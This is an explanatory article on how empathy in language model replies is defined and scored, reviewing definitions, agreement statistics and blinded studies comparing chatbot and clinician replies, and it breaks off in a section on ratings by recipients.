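# How empathy in language model replies is measured, and why the measurements are disputed

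## What an empathy score is supposed to measure

Computational empathy is the modelling or display of empathic behaviour by an artificial system. Research on it goes back to the early 1990s, when engineers began building robots and animated characters that responded to a person's mood with facial expressions, gestures or tone of voice. Most of the interest has since moved to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to what users type. People now talk to these models about bereavements, diagnoses and break-ups, and researchers who study how well the models respond usually give each reply a number, called an empathy score. A person or a program may assign the score, but someone first has to decide what it measures.

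Suppose someone writes, "Dad's scan results come on Thursday. I keep refreshing the portal and I can't sleep." A model might reply, "I'm so sorry you're going through this. That sounds incredibly hard, and I'm here for you." Or it might reply, "Nothing can appear before Thursday, but each refresh feels as if it might end the waiting. Is there one result you're dreading, or is it the not knowing?"

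A rater who takes empathy to mean warmth will prefer the first reply, while one who takes it to mean understanding what this person is going through will prefer the second, since the first would suit a lost job or the death of a pet equally well. Neither rater is wrong. Some scoring schemes avoid the choice by scoring these qualities separately. EPITOME, a widely used scheme from 2020, scores emotional reactions separately from interpretations and explorations. When there is only a single score from 1 to 5, the rater has to choose one meaning, and readers usually aren't told which.

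### Understanding, feeling and concern

The commonest division is between cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's state, and affective empathy, which is responding to it with feeling or warmth. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, set beside these a "motivated" empathy: concern for the other person's welfare, which other writers call compassion or sympathy. They have reasons for keeping the three apart. Some people have trouble working out what another person knows or believes and still react to that person's emotions appropriately, and other people show the reverse pattern. Brain-imaging studies find different networks at work in the two cases. And understanding someone, or even feeling with them, does not always produce any wish to help. (A competent swindler understands the victim very well.)

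Many definitions also require a distinction between self and other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to separate empathy from emotional contagion, in which one person catches another's mood.

Researchers do not agree on what each label covers. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) treats identifying what another person feels as cognitive empathy and producing a response that fits the feeling as affective empathy. *SENSE-7* (2025), a taxonomy and dataset built on users' own ratings of their conversations with AI, places recognizing feelings under affective understanding. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model affective empathy means "feeling what they are feeling". So two papers may both report an affective empathy score when one checked whether the reply identified the right emotion and the other checked whether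 it sounded warm. The first reply about the scan would do badly on one of those checks and well on the other.

Psychology has no agreed definition of empathy. According to *EmpathiSEr* (2025), Guthridge and Giummarra analysed the content of 146 definitions, sorted them into six dimensions and proposed another definition, built around the ability "to experience affective and cognitive states of another person". Anyone who applies that definition to a language model has to decide how to interpret "experience" before scoring anything. Among newer proposals, *A transdisciplinary framework for empathy research* divides empathy into physiological mirroring, affective response, cognitive understanding and a stage of appraisal or decision.

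### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

A second division, which cuts across the first, is where in an exchange empathy occurs. In *The empathy cycle*, Barrett-Lennard (1981) described three phases in counselling. The listener first resonates inwardly with what the other person has expressed, then tries to convey that understanding, and finally the other person becomes aware of having been understood. A counsellor may be moved but express it clumsily, or express it well to a client who is too upset to take it in. Barrett-Lennard concluded that measures from different phases would "at best be moderately associated", and in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (1993) he described the phases as semi-autonomous. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), who pooled studies of therapists' empathy and clients' outcomes, called his account perhaps the most practical available.

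The wording of a reply can directly show only expressed empathy. Nursing researchers have long worked within that limit. *Exploring Registered Psychiatric Nurses' Responses towards Service Users* describes the staff-patient interaction response scale, which scores nurses' written answers to hypothetical patients only for expressed empathy, the middle phase of Barrett-Lennard's account. Perceived empathy is how understood or cared for a reply makes someone feel, so measuring it requires asking a person. The recipient, who shared the problem and got the reply, is best placed to answer, but researchers very often ask an outside reader to rate a reply written to somebody else. Barrett-Lennard's third phase belongs to the recipient alone, so an outside reader's rating is a judgement of the expression, or a guess at how the reply made the recipient feel.

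Scoring a model's replies cannot establish whether it feels empathy, because a model can produce caring language while working purely as a text-prediction system, as *Agentic Large Language Models* puts it. A more modest question is whether a model represents the user's emotion internally and uses that representation to compose its answer. *From Encoding to Generation* treats this question as open despite high ratings from human readers, and answering it requires examining the model's internal workings as well as its replies. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçın, 2026) observes that older rule-based systems and current language models both aim to express empathy, whether or not a machine could ever feel it. *SENSE-7* treats any inner resonance as irrelevant and considers only whether the user perceives behaviour that shows understanding.

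That is a reasonable decision for a measuring instrument, but it has an odd consequence. On its face, "I'm so sorry" reports a feeling, so a rater who gives it marks for affective empathy is rewarding a report that nobody has checked is true.

Barrett-Lennard's prediction may also help explain why scoring methods disagree. A score for expressed empathy and a recipient's rating may correlate only moderately because they measure different phases of empathy, even if each measures its phase well.

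### Why tests of human empathy do not carry over

Psychologists have measured empathy in people for more than half a century. *Evaluating Empathy in Artificial Agents* (Yalçın, 2019) reviews the main families of tests and finds an obstacle to using nearly every one on artificial agents. Most are self-reports. The Empathy Quotient, for instance, has 60 statements (20 of them filler), such as "I am good at predicting how someone will feel". A language model can answer "strongly agree", but its answer is generated text and doesn't draw on a person's knowledge of their own habits. Physiological measures record signals such as heart rate or brain activity, which a language model doesn't have. Ratings by trained observers are hard to automate. Performance tests don't rely on self-knowledge, but each probes one ability, often through a particular sense. One well-known test shows 36 photographs of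 the eye region and asks which of four words fits what the person is thinking or feeling.

The questionnaires that adapt most easily to programs are those filled in by someone other than the person being rated. The CARE measure asks patients ten questions about how their doctor did, including how well the doctor understood their concerns, and a user could answer much the same questions about a program. Some researchers had also converted self-report questionnaires so that users rated a robot or virtual character, but Yalçın pointed out that nobody had validated the converted versions.

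Yalçın proposed evaluating empathy at two levels. At the system level, people interact with the complete agent, or watch someone else do so, and judge its empathy as a whole. At the feature level, the researcher tests each component ability separately: recognising and expressing emotion, regulating emotion, and the cognitive work of appraising a situation or taking another's perspective. Feature-level tests are included because errors in one ability can lead to errors in another. An agent that misreads a frightened face will also misjudge what the situation means to the person, and a low overall rating would not show which ability failed first.

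Another weakness of overall ratings is that factors unrelated to empathy can raise or lower them. Yalçın listed the user's mood, personality, culture and experience with computers; the agent's role, since people expect more friendliness from a companion than from a trainer; and the agent's looks, fluency and response time.

Yalçın (2023) tested the method in *How (not) to Evaluate Computational Empathy*, using an embodied conversational agent, an animated character that responds to a person in real time through several channels at once. The character handled patient intake for a university counselling service. The user study broadly supported the method. The component measures, together with factors not directly related to empathy, helped explain changes in how empathic users found the agent. Those other factors had a significant influence, as the 2019 paper had warned. The agent also scored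 higher for empathy than its human counterpart. But the questionnaire used to evaluate overall empathy had poor reliability, meaning that its results were not consistent enough to trust, so any comparison with a human that depends on it is also unreliable. Yalçın called for a measure designed for artificial agents.

The two-level scheme fits a language model less well than it fits such a character. The older agents had separate modules for reading emotion and choosing a behaviour, and a researcher could test each one. A language model uses a single learned system to turn the user's message into a reply. A researcher can still give it separate tasks, such as naming the user's emotion, but a model that does this well may not use the same ability when it writes a consoling reply.

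*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pooled studies that compared chatbots with clinicians. Only one of those studies used a validated measure of empathy, CARE, and eight relied on a single scale from 1 to 5.

### What researchers had in mind

Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, classified 48 language technology papers by how each described and evaluated empathy. Twenty-eight lacked a clear description: eight gave none, ten left readers to infer an abstract idea of empathy from the task or system, and ten gave a description that was vague or hard to distinguish from related ideas such as sympathy or emotion recognition. Seventeen explicitly grounded their description in theory, and three described how particular behaviours relate to empathy.

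Nineteen papers used a single label or rating that covered only emotional empathy, the reviewers' name for the affective kind, while eight used several items covering both emotional and cognitive empathy. Even papers that defined empathy as having several sides often evaluated it with a single emotional rating. A system could therefore score well by detecting that the user was sad and answering in a matching tone, which is more or less what the first reply about the scan does.

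The reviewers concluded that absent or abstract definitions lead to low construct validity, meaning that the scores do not dependably measure empathy. They based this on what the papers left out and did not re-score any system to demonstrate it. Two years later, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024) surveyed 21 empathetic dialogue systems and similarly complained that studies tend to rely on one empathy score, which nobody can reproduce and which hides the concept's several dimensions.

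Lahnala and colleagues also pointed to a method from psychology that, as far as they knew, no work in language technology had used. Psychologists who study empathic accuracy ask an observer what another person was thinking and feeling, then compare the observer's answer with that person's own account. The method would measure cognitive empathy against the only source with direct knowledge of those thoughts and feelings.

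*The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) examined whether definitions make a practical difference, using 18 labelling tasks from nine English datasets, all about empathy or something close to it. For each of the 306 ordered pairs of tasks, the researchers trained a language model on the first task and then the second, and compared it with a model trained only on the second. If two tasks capture related things, training on the first should help with the second.

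Transfer from one empathy task to another rarely produced statistically significant gains and much more often produced significant losses. Two of the researchers had rated each task on how detailed its definition of empathy was, how directly its labels corresponded to that definition, and how far one could expect empathy to appear in that kind of text. Differences between tasks in the first two ratings predicted the outcome of transfer better than anything else the researchers tried, including dataset size and text similarity. Tasks whose labels named specific components of empathy helped other tasks most often and harmed them least.

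An empathy label can lose the detail of the definition behind it. One dataset is based on a theory with six dimensions along which one person may appraise another's situation, but its annotators considered all six at once and gave a single rating. Researchers grouped these labels with EPITOME's and found that pre-training on other tasks never significantly improved performance on labels of this kind.

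The evidence is limited because two people rated the definitions, the authors grouped the tasks through discussion, and a label that transfers well is not necessarily valid. Still, the experiment shows that one dataset labeled "empathy" cannot be substituted for another without a check.

### One definition per use

Schaich Borg and Read make a good case against seeking a single definition of empathy, using three medical examples. A program that answers medical questions online has to acknowledge the patient's worry and keep the patient willing to ask again, and a rough idea of whether the person feels good or bad may be enough for that. An assistant for someone with dementia needs to know more accurately what that person feels and believes, and sometimes what they can see, as when it guides them home past traffic. Neither system has to feel anything. For long-term care or therapy, Schaich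 Borg and Read adopt a definition under which the patient must feel truly cared for, and on some accounts that requires a carer with real feelings. They write that no current system meets this standard and that it may never be possible to build one that does.

They list 17 such distinctions and advise developers to work out which ones a product needs, then tell users which ones it has. On this view, the two replies about the scan need not be ranked on a single scale of empathy. A service whose main risk is that frightened people stop asking questions might reasonably choose the first.

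The argument defends having many definitions, but it doesn't help the 28 papers that had no clear one. If empathy means one thing in a question-answering service and another in therapy, a score from the first is weak evidence about the second, and rankings of models by empathy lose much of their meaning. Someone still has to write a definition for each use, in enough detail for raters to apply it.

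In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the broad idea of "digital empathy" into an explicit list of things an observer could find in a text, before anyone builds a test or instructs a rater. They call this step systematization. They compared three specifications. OpenAI's o3 model wrote one from a single prompt. A group of agents running on the same model wrote another after gathering literature, simulating a panel of experts and criticising their own drafts. The researchers made the third by translating the *SENSE-7* taxonomy into the same format.

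The agents' version is precise, but its fixed word lists can misclassify replies. It detects anxiety by the words "anxious", "worried", "nervous", "scared" and "afraid", so it misses "dreading" in the second reply about the scan. It detects emotional support by the phrases "here for you", "listen" or "understand", so the first reply passes, but "I don't understand why you're upset" would pass too. The *SENSE-7* version is not precise enough. It explains its dimensions and gives examples, but it doesn't define the difference between one grade and the next on its scale from "Very Poor" to "Very Good".

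An expert on relationships between people and AI spent about 15 hours reviewing the three documents. For clarity, the single-prompt version scored 4 out of 5, the *SENSE-7* version scored 2, and the agents' version scored 1. For how finely they drew distinctions, the agents' version scored 4, the single-prompt version scored 3, and the *SENSE-7* version scored 1. The scores come from one expert, who was also a co-author, so they are better read as a list of strengths and faults than as a ranking.

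Agarwal and colleagues applied each specification to the same texts and measured how well the labels from one could predict the labels from another. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than knowing how common each label is. The two machine-written versions predicted each other at 0.28 and 0.32, while every pairing with *SENSE-7* fell between 0.12 and 0.17. For hate-based rhetoric, the other concept in the study, the scores ran from about 0.35 to 0.5. The three specifications of digital empathy thus labeled the same texts largely differently, and the closer match between the two machine-written ones may be partly because the same model wrote both. The study did not test whether raters who work from such a specification produce better scores. The benefit so far is that critics can see the phrase list and object to it, which they cannot do with a definition that exists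 only in a rater's head.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

Once empathy is defined, a score for it can be judged in several ways, including by its reliability and its construct validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent scorings of the same text agree. Construct validity is how well the score measures the concept it is named after. A reliable score can still lack construct validity. For example, a program that counted the letters in a reply would give the same answer every time but would not measure empathy.

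Discriminant validity is the extent to which a score avoids measuring things it should not. If padding a reply with three empty sentences raises its empathy score, the score partly measures length. Another test is whether the score predicts outcomes that matter outside the study. Schaich Borg and Read cite findings that patients who feel their doctors care about them are more likely to take their medication and to disclose information useful for diagnosis. Those findings concern what patients felt, so a score computed from the text of a reply would need its own evidence that it predicts the same benefits.

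The terminology also varies here. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) uses "predictive validity" to mean whether a trained model can learn to reproduce the labels. This is useful to know, but it has no bearing on patients.

Papers usually report reliability as an agreement statistic, and the plain percentage of agreement can be badly misleading. In an invented example, two raters each label 100 replies as empathic or not.

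| | Rater B: empathic | Rater B: not empathic |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: empathic | 89 | 5 |
| Rater A: not empathic | 5 | 1 |

They agree on 90 replies out of 100. But each of them called 94 replies empathic, and two people handing out that label at random, 94 times in 100, would agree very often too. They would both say "empathic" in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of cases and both say "not empathic" in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4%, for a chance agreement of about 88.7%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

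kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the raters had split the replies evenly between the two labels and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.8.

Because so few replies seemed unempathic to either rater, they had little chance to show that they could tell empathic replies from unempathic ones, so the low figure does not prove that they were careless. This situation is likely with language models, because human readers tend to rate their replies as highly empathic and the scores bunch at the top of the scale.

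Three other statistics recur in this literature. Weighted kappa suits graded scales because it penalises a disagreement between 1 and 5 more heavily than one between 4 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with more than two scorers and with missing ratings. Spearman correlation compares only the order in which two scorers rank the replies, so a rater who gives every reply exactly one point more than a colleague correlates perfectly with that colleague, even though they never give the same reply the same score. Ignoring such differences can be useful, because *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) found that users applied different standards to the same text, with large differences in both the average and the spread of their ratings.

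## Ratings by people reading someone else's conversation

Most of the evidence that language models write empathically comes from ratings by people who weren't part of the conversation. Researchers take messages from people who have a problem and collect a human reply and a model's reply to each one. They hide the source of each reply and ask readers to score it for empathy on a short scale, often from 1 to 5. The model's replies usually get a higher average score than the human ones.

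The design has strengths. Both replies answer the same message, so an unusually sad message can't favour one side, and readers who don't know the source of a reply can't let it affect their ratings. Researchers can also use old messages without tracing the people who sent them. But researchers have to make many choices about the procedure, and some of them can change the size of the gap or even its direction.

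### Choices that move the score

Rubin, Li and colleagues found in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* that people rate a reply lower when they think a machine wrote it, so it matters whether a study hides the source. Early studies often didn't hide it, or included no human replies. Sorin and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Empathy*, reviewed 12 studies published in 2023, and only two hid from readers whether a person or a model had written the reply.

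Even when researchers hide who wrote a reply, raters may still guess that it came from a model, because models have recognisable habits of style. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) trained a simple program on word, phrase and emoji counts to tell which of three models had written a reply, and it scored between 0.86 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The program wasn't tested on telling models from people, but an attentive reader may well notice similar cues. It's unclear that such suspicion would lower a model's ratings much. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), the replies that looked most obviously machine-written still did well against the human ones.

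The wording of the question affects which kind of empathy readers score. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) asked how "empathetic or friendly" a response was, so a cheerful reply that misunderstood the patient could score well. Other researchers asked about compassion, or about how well the answer conveyed understanding and care. Very few asked separately about cognitive and emotional empathy, as one cancer study did.

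Agreement between raters also depends on the number of grades in the scale. In *Are Large Language Models More Empathetic than Humans?*, Welivita and Pu (2024) had 100 people rate replies on both a three-grade and a five-grade scale. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was low on both, at 0.28 with three grades and 0.18 with five. One stranger's score for one reply is therefore of very little use, but an average over thousands of ratings can still be informative because some of the disagreement cancels out.

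Ratings can also depend on who the readers are and which language the answers are in. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, the review introduced in the previous section, includes a study in which rheumatologists and people with lupus rated answers to questions about lupus on a scale from 0 to 10. For answers in Chinese, the rheumatologists put ChatGPT ahead by 0.48 points, while the patients' preference for it was too small to distinguish from chance. For answers in English, the patients put ChatGPT ahead by 1.32 points, while the rheumatologists saw no clear difference.

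Raters may see competing replies side by side or replies from only one source. Side-by-side rating cancels out differences between strict and generous raters, but it can make an ordinary, kind reply look cold next to an effusive one. Welivita and Pu avoided that contrast by dividing 1,000 raters into five groups of 200. One group rated only human replies, and each of the other four rated replies from a single model. All the replies answered the same 2,000 opening messages, which covered 32 emotions, including pride and dread.

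In relative terms, GPT-4 still received about 31% more "Good" ratings than the humans, LLaMA-2 24% more, Mixtral 21% more and Gemini Pro 10% more. The test statistic published for GPT-4 implies that about two-thirds of its ratings were "Good", compared with about half for the human replies. So the models' lead can't be purely an effect of showing replies side by side.

### The forum study of 2023

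The best-known comparison of this kind, and one of the first, is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public posts medical questions and volunteers answer them. The forum's moderators verify the credentials of health professionals, and every question in the sample already had an answer from a physician. In December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, in a fresh session and saved the reply. They deleted giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence".

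Three clinicians from a team of five read each question with both answers in random order. They chose the better answer, then rated both for quality and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided", the latter on a five-point scale from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic". The researchers averaged the three scores, reasoning that there was no correct score to check them against.

The clinicians preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of its replies "empathetic" or "very empathetic", against 4.6% of the physicians' replies. They therefore rated more than half of the chatbot's replies below "empathetic". The ratio of almost ten to one is so large mainly because so few of the physicians' replies were rated "empathetic" or higher.

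Some published examples make the physicians' scores easy to understand. In one, a person who had splashed bleach in one eye asked about going blind. The physician wrote, "Sounds like you will be fine," and added advice to flush the eye and a number for poison control. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear about the accident, then explained how to rinse the eye, when to seek help and why blindness was unlikely. The chatbot's reply scored 4.67 for empathy, and the physician's scored 2.33.

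In another example, the chatbot's higher empathy score is harder to explain by warmth. Someone had run into a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed the symptoms that would call for an emergency visit. The chatbot gave a longer list with explanations and, in the published version, expressed no sympathy. It again scored 4.67 for empathy and the physician 2.33, although the raters gave the physician's answer the higher mark for quality. Perhaps they treated thoroughness as a sign of care, which is a defensible reading of "bedside manner" but not quite what most definitions of empathy describe.

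All five raters were authors of the paper. They knew what the study was about but not which answer came from the chatbot. A later study, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, repeated the comparison with a large online sample and again found higher empathy ratings for the chatbot, so the result doesn't depend on those five people.

### Who wrote the human replies

The forum study's comparison group is a more serious problem. The physicians were answering strangers for free, in their own time. Their replies averaged 52 words, with half between 17 and 62, while the chatbot's averaged 211. A doctor who writes two lines to tell someone whether to go to hospital may not be trying to console them. The physicians' replies are therefore a poor sample of how doctors talk to their own patients, though they fairly represent what people get on the forum.

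Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap. According to Lee and colleagues, the chatbot still scored higher when Ayers and colleagues compared it with only the longest physician replies. But a long factual answer differs from an attempt to comfort someone, so a better test needs human writers who are trying to be empathic.

Lee and colleagues chose 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work. They asked a research assistant trained in psychology, who didn't know the hypothesis, to write the reply that would best help each person feel better, in 100 to 150 words. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral were given the same word limit and told to write an appropriate, empathic response. Online raters then scored the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. The human replies averaged 3.41, Mistral's 3.70, and GPT-4 Turbo's and Llama 2's both 4.09.

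The researchers also had GPT-4 write some deliberately unempathic replies as a positive control, to check that the raters could detect a known difference. These replies averaged 2.21. Asking GPT-4 for a very high level of empathy raised its average only to 4.14, not a statistically significant gain. Either the ordinary prompt already produced about as much empathy as the model could express, or the raters had little room left on the scale to give higher scores.

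This is better evidence than the forum study that models can beat a person who is trying, but it covers only one person. A different writer might have scored 3.0 or 4.2, and 15 posts by a single assistant can't show how much writers vary.

Welivita and Pu's human replies have a different problem. They came from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. One worker picked an emotion and invented or recalled a situation to fit it, and the other, who hadn't been told the emotion, responded. In one conversation the first worker says that a grandmother keeps sending food. The second replies that "some habits die hard" and adds that his own mother does the same, although he is a grown man. The rater marked this reply "Bad", though it's friendly and many people would take the shared experience as a sign of fellow feeling.

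The models had an advantage over the crowdworkers because the models' prompt defined cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy and told them to respond empathically. Welivita and Pu gave the same definitions to the raters, in a tutorial before they began, but not to the crowdworkers. In earlier work by the same researchers, GPT-4 had scored better with this prompt than with a basic one, so the prompt probably contributed to the gap.

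Replies written by health professionals can also be rated as less compassionate than a language model's. For *Empathy AI in healthcare*, a researcher at the University of Cambridge recruited health workers online to answer nine invented scenarios, such as telling a patient about a serious illness. Thirty raters gave the health workers' replies 2.6 out of 5 for compassion and gave ChatGPT's and Claude's 4.1 each. But the health workers spent only 8 to 15 minutes in total on the nine scenarios, for modest pay, and were not answering real patients.

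Chinese doctors on a paid consultation service did much better. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the doctors' original answers to 239 questions about autism from the service with answers from ChatGPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model. Three senior physicians, who were also co-authors, rated the answers without knowing their source. They gave 43.5% of the doctors' answers one of the top two grades for empathy, compared with 62.3% of ChatGPT's and 36.0% of ERNIE Bot's.

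The corresponding figure for the Reddit physicians was 4.6%. He and colleagues suggest that doctors may take more trouble over paid consultations, but the two studies also differ in language, subject, raters and the wording of the grades, so payment can't explain all of the difference. The 4.6% figure describes replies on one forum and doesn't measure the empathy of physicians in general.

### Pooling the studies

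*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reviews 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the human professionals. The reviewers could combine data from 13 studies, though not exactly the same 13, and found a standardized mean difference of 0.87 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

A standardized mean difference is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. It lets researchers combine studies that used a scale from 1 to 5 with others that used 0 to 10. If the ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread for both sources, the difference also gives the chance that a randomly chosen rating of an AI reply is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human one:

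chance = Φ(0.87 / √2) ≈ 0.73

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The chance would be 50% if the sources did not differ, so 73% is a clear advantage, though the human reply would still be ahead in about a quarter of random pairings. The reviewers also express the result as roughly two points on a ten-point scale. This assumes a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and the gap in points would be smaller if raters' scores were less spread out.

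The results behind the pooled figure vary greatly between studies. The reviewers report an I² of 97%, meaning they attribute nearly all of this variation to real differences between the studies rather than to chance. The table shows a selection of results, where positive numbers mean that AI scored higher.

| What the replies were about | Who wrote the human replies | Model | Standardized mean difference |
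|---|---|---|---|
| Patient complaints | Patient relations officers | GPT-4 | 2.08 |
| Reddit health questions | Volunteer physicians | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 |
| Autism | Physicians on a paid service | GPT-4 | 0.80 |
| Hospital reception queries | Reception nurses | GPT-3.5, supervised by people | 0.79 |
| Messages to a clinic | Patients' own clinicians and staff | GPT-4 | 0.48 |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | GPT-4 | 0.23 |
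| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 |
| Skin conditions | Patients' own dermatologists | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 |

Because the results vary this much, the average is a poor predictor of what another study would find. The nine GPT-4 studies average 1.03 standard deviations, and the reviewers estimate the variance of the true effect between studies at 0.19. Given those figures, a similar study could plausibly find anything from no difference to a gap of about 2.1 standard deviations. The four GPT-3.5 studies average 0.51, with a confidence interval that includes zero, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. The pooled result covers only these two models, both of which are now old.

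In only two of the 15 studies, the professionals were answering their own patients and had access to the patients' records. The clinic-message study (0.48) and the dermatology study (−0.99) both fell below the pooled average. Two studies are too few to settle anything, and the clinic-message study didn't use an ordinary scale. Its raters first judged whether a draft was usable and could then tick empathy as a reason. Still, these two studies are the closest of the 15 to everyday care, and they offer the least support for a large AI advantage.

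In the multiple sclerosis study, which used the CARE measure, ChatGPT led by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. This study was also unusual in that it compared replies to only four questions, so its result doesn't establish that better questionnaires shrink the gap.

Two more recent reviews reach similar conclusions. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies on the subject and pooled empathy scores from four, which gave a standardized mean difference of 1.02. This is only partly new evidence, because three of the four studies also appear in the 2025 review, which put their effects at 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15. The fourth found practically no difference. The simple average of these four effects is about 0.6, and the usual weighting is unlikely to raise it to 1.02, so the two reviews must have calculated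 some effects differently. Richter and colleagues also used no formal tool to assess risk of bias.

The other is *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong and colleagues (2026) of research on empathy from AI and from humans, with a companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*. Ong and colleagues distinguish two effects. Readers rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, and they rate any text as less empathic when they believe it came from AI. Blind comparisons measure only the first effect. Ong and colleagues add that people still prefer human empathy, even though they sometimes rate AI's higher.

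### Objections, and studies that went the other way

The 2025 review rated nine of its 15 studies at moderate risk of bias and six at serious risk. Seven used a curated set of patient questions, which the researchers might have chosen in a way that favored one side. In two, a human expert checked the AI's replies and could block unsafe ones, so the ratings reflected the expert's screening as well as the AI's writing. Only three reported any test of reliability. Every comparison relied on written text, which excludes the nods and pauses a doctor might use to show understanding in person.

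No study in the review had the person who asked the question rate the reply's empathy. Some used "patient proxies", people with the same illness or in a similar position, and others used clinicians, students or members of the public. Even a proxy who knows multiple sclerosis well from having it doesn't know what the person asking was afraid of when they wrote the message.

The natural reply is that the result keeps recurring. Models scored higher with both clinicians and patients as readers, in English and in Chinese, and on both medical questions and quarrels at work. They outscored both hurried volunteers and an assistant told to be kind. A flaw peculiar to one study can't explain all of these results. I² describes how much the effects differ in size, but most of them favor the models.

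That reply addresses errors that vary from study to study, but not the features that nearly all the studies share: a single written reply, a reader with no stake in it, and human writers who often had less time or less instruction than the model. If any of these features favours models, repeating the design will reproduce the advantage. The exceptions are therefore informative, especially where they depart from the usual set-up.

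In the dermatology study, physician raters found the dermatologists significantly more empathic than ChatGPT. Other raters also favored the dermatologists, but not significantly. Another dermatology study counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in transcripts. Clinicians used more of these overall than Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, but the model used more expressions of compassion. The researchers had not prompted the model to sound empathic and did not mention blinding, so the study is a weak counterexample.

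Richter and colleagues describe a 2025 study of inflammatory bowel disease by Yan and colleagues. Across 1,578 paired evaluations, ChatGPT averaged about 3.98 out of 5 for empathy and the gastroenterologists 3.95. Richter and colleagues suggest that the gap may have been small because the questions were technical, or because these doctors wrote fairly empathic answers and left the model little room to do better. On excerpts from consultations with several turns, the raters found ChatGPT less empathic than the doctors.

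That last result deserves a follow-up, because most of the other studies rate one reply at a time and couldn't have detected it. A phrase that sounds caring at first can sound mechanical by the fourth message. Sorin and colleagues mention two studies in which ChatGPT repeated its expressions of empathy too often.

In He and colleagues' study, ERNIE Bot did no better than the physicians on empathy, so not all language models have the advantage. The researchers had expected ERNIE Bot to do better than ChatGPT with Chinese patients because it was trained on more Chinese text, but it did worse.

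### From rated empathy to care

Across these studies, outside readers who see a single written reply without knowing its source usually perceive more empathy in a capable model's text than in the human text researchers chose for comparison. The size of the gap depends heavily on who wrote the human text.

Empathy is only one part of care, and the reply that raters score highest for empathy is not always the one they judge best overall. In the study by He and colleagues, three raters gave ChatGPT the higher score for empathy but found the physicians' answers more useful. When asked to pick the best response, they chose the physician's in 46.9% of evaluations and ChatGPT's in 34.9%.

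Empathy scales don't measure factual errors or potential harm, and a warm reply can contain either. In the study by Armbruster and colleagues, physicians flagged a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. According to Richter and colleagues, the patients didn't notice the potential harm and still found those answers useful. The human experts in that study gave more potentially harmful answers than ChatGPT did. But in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, where health professionals asked difficult questions about medication, chatbot answers contained factual errors three to eight times as often as physicians' answers.

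The evidence does not establish the 2025 review's inference that written exchanges with AI are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. To show that, researchers would have to follow patients who received AI replies and find out whether they felt dismissed, stopped asking questions or ignored the advice. The review acknowledges that the effect on patient outcomes remains uncertain.

Readers can easily mistake whose opinion these scores represent. Sorin and colleagues write that "patients preferred" the chatbot's answers in the forum study, but the raters were clinicians, and none of the 195 people who had posted the questions took part. This matters because, as the 2025 review notes, health professionals and patients have been shown to rate empathy differently.

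## Ratings by the person who receives the reply

The person who asked for help knows things about their situation that an outside reader can only guess. For example, if someone waiting for scan results is asked in a reply whether they dread one of them in particular, only they know whether the question identified their real fear or pried into something they had hoped not to discuss.

Recipients also judge a reply by what they wanted from it. Someone who wanted a listener may give a low rating to a reply that offers advice, or the reverse, even if the reply reads well to a stranger. Outside experiments, recipients usually know whether a person or a program is answering. All of this affects how cared for they feel, but their ratings are hard to check.

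Concannon and Tomalin (2023) explain in *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems* why researchers can't test the reliability of recipients' ratings in the usual way, by calculating how closely independent recipients agree. Each conversation has one user and so yields one user's rating. A second person can't go through the same conversation, because the system may answer the same message differently next time.

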